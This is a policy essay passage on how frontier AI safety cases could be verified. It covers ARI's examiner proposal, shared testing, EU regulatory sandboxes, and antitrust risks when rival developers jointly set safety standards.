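The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the government to provide the first reviewers. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes federal standards for companies that train the largest models and spend at least $100 million a year on training. Government examiners would test the models and inspect each company's safety practices. ARI proposes government examiners because no healthy market in independent verifiers exists yet.

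If such a market develops, private verifiers would take over some of the work in stages. At first, a government team and a verifier chosen by the developer would both examine each type of risk. Later, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. The government would always do some examinations itself, and it alone would decide whether a developer's safety framework was good enough.

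ARI's plan would shift to taxpayers much of the cost of training reviewers. Examiners who learned from one developer's case could use that experience with the next, even if the evidence stayed confidential. Developers would still pay to prepare their own cases, and later developers would pay nothing to earlier ones.

Two parts of the plan could make going first less attractive. If officials and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to stop developing or deploying the model until they settled the dispute. A new kind of safeguard is more likely to cause such a dispute than a familiar one. The regulator could also make one company's stronger safeguard a minimum requirement for everyone, and the level of protection could never fall afterwards. A company that could easily repeat its success would gain because its rivals would have to catch up, but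 one that had barely managed it might prefer not to tell the regulator about it.

### Shared tests and sandboxes

Developers have begun to share some of the testing. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Anthropic is also drafting a scale for jailbreaks with several competitors, which goes further by trying to produce a common measure. Work like this reduces the disadvantage of going first, because every partner does some of the work before any of them submits a safety case. But it doesn't reward a company for submitting, and a test that several companies share can lead them all to miss the same problem.

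A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a new product under supervision while officials learn about it. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to run or join one. If the company follows the plan it agreed with the officials, and follows their advice in good faith, the officials can't fine it for breaking the act. The company remains liable for harm to other people. At the end, it gets a report it can use as evidence that it complies with the law.

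Supervision before launch protects a first submitter from part of the risk of refusal, because officials can raise objections early. Later submitters may learn little from it, because officials can publish their report only if the company agrees, and the company has no obvious reason to help its competitors. Governments could offer cheaper or faster supervision to companies that agree to publish.

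Sandboxes are also better suited to products built with AI than to frontier models. National authorities run most of them, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. A small trial may miss dangers that appear only when millions of people use a model, or when a skilled attacker spends weeks on it. The 13-day limited preview of GPT-5.6 was in some ways an informal sandbox. A frontier developer might accept a trial that short, but the preview produced no public report for the next company to learn from.

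### When rivals write the standard

Companies that share costs have to talk to each other, and competition law limits what they can agree. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros for colluding on diesel exhaust cleaning. Daimler also took part but avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The three companies had held technical meetings about a fluid that removes pollution from the exhaust. The Commission did not object to their cooperating on the technology, but they had also agreed on the size of the fluid tanks and told each other that none of them would clean exhaust gases more thoroughly than the law required. AI developers that agreed on how much testing was enough could restrict competition in the same way, and each would lose its reason to do more.

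Rivals can also use a safety standard to keep out a competitor. In 1980, American makers of steel tubing for electrical wires tried to stop a widely used building code from approving plastic tubing. They and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the change, which lost 394 to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that competition law applied to this campaign. Large AI developers could similarly favour a test that only companies with huge computing budgets could afford, whether or not it measured danger well.

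Good intentions are a weak defence under competition law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding by engineers protected the public from unsafe structures. The Directors' Contact Group's *Fair, Transparent and Non-Discriminatory Cost Sharing in SIEFs* warned chemical companies that an unfair formula for sharing costs might break competition law as well as REACH. An agreement between AI developers to delay their models until all of them had a certain safeguard would be riskier, because it would directly limit what customers could buy.

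Having the government write the standard removes some of these risks, but officials may depend on the companies for expertise. ARI would let developers advise on the rules without writing them. Developers would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and verifiers would have to rotate between developers. No verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from any one developer.

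The limit on revenue would be hard to apply in such a small industry. A verifier that worked only for four equally large developers would earn 25 per cent of its revenue from each, so any lower limit would force it to find other clients. ARI would adjust the limit to the size of the market, which would make the limit workable but weaker. Comparing two independent examinations of the same developer is probably a better safeguard, because if one verifier was too lenient, the other might contradict its findings.

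Developers could also pool money for tests without deciding together what counts as a pass. They could pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would hire outside experts to design the tests and would set the pass mark itself. A new company could use the tests for a published fee, and any developer could do more than the minimum.
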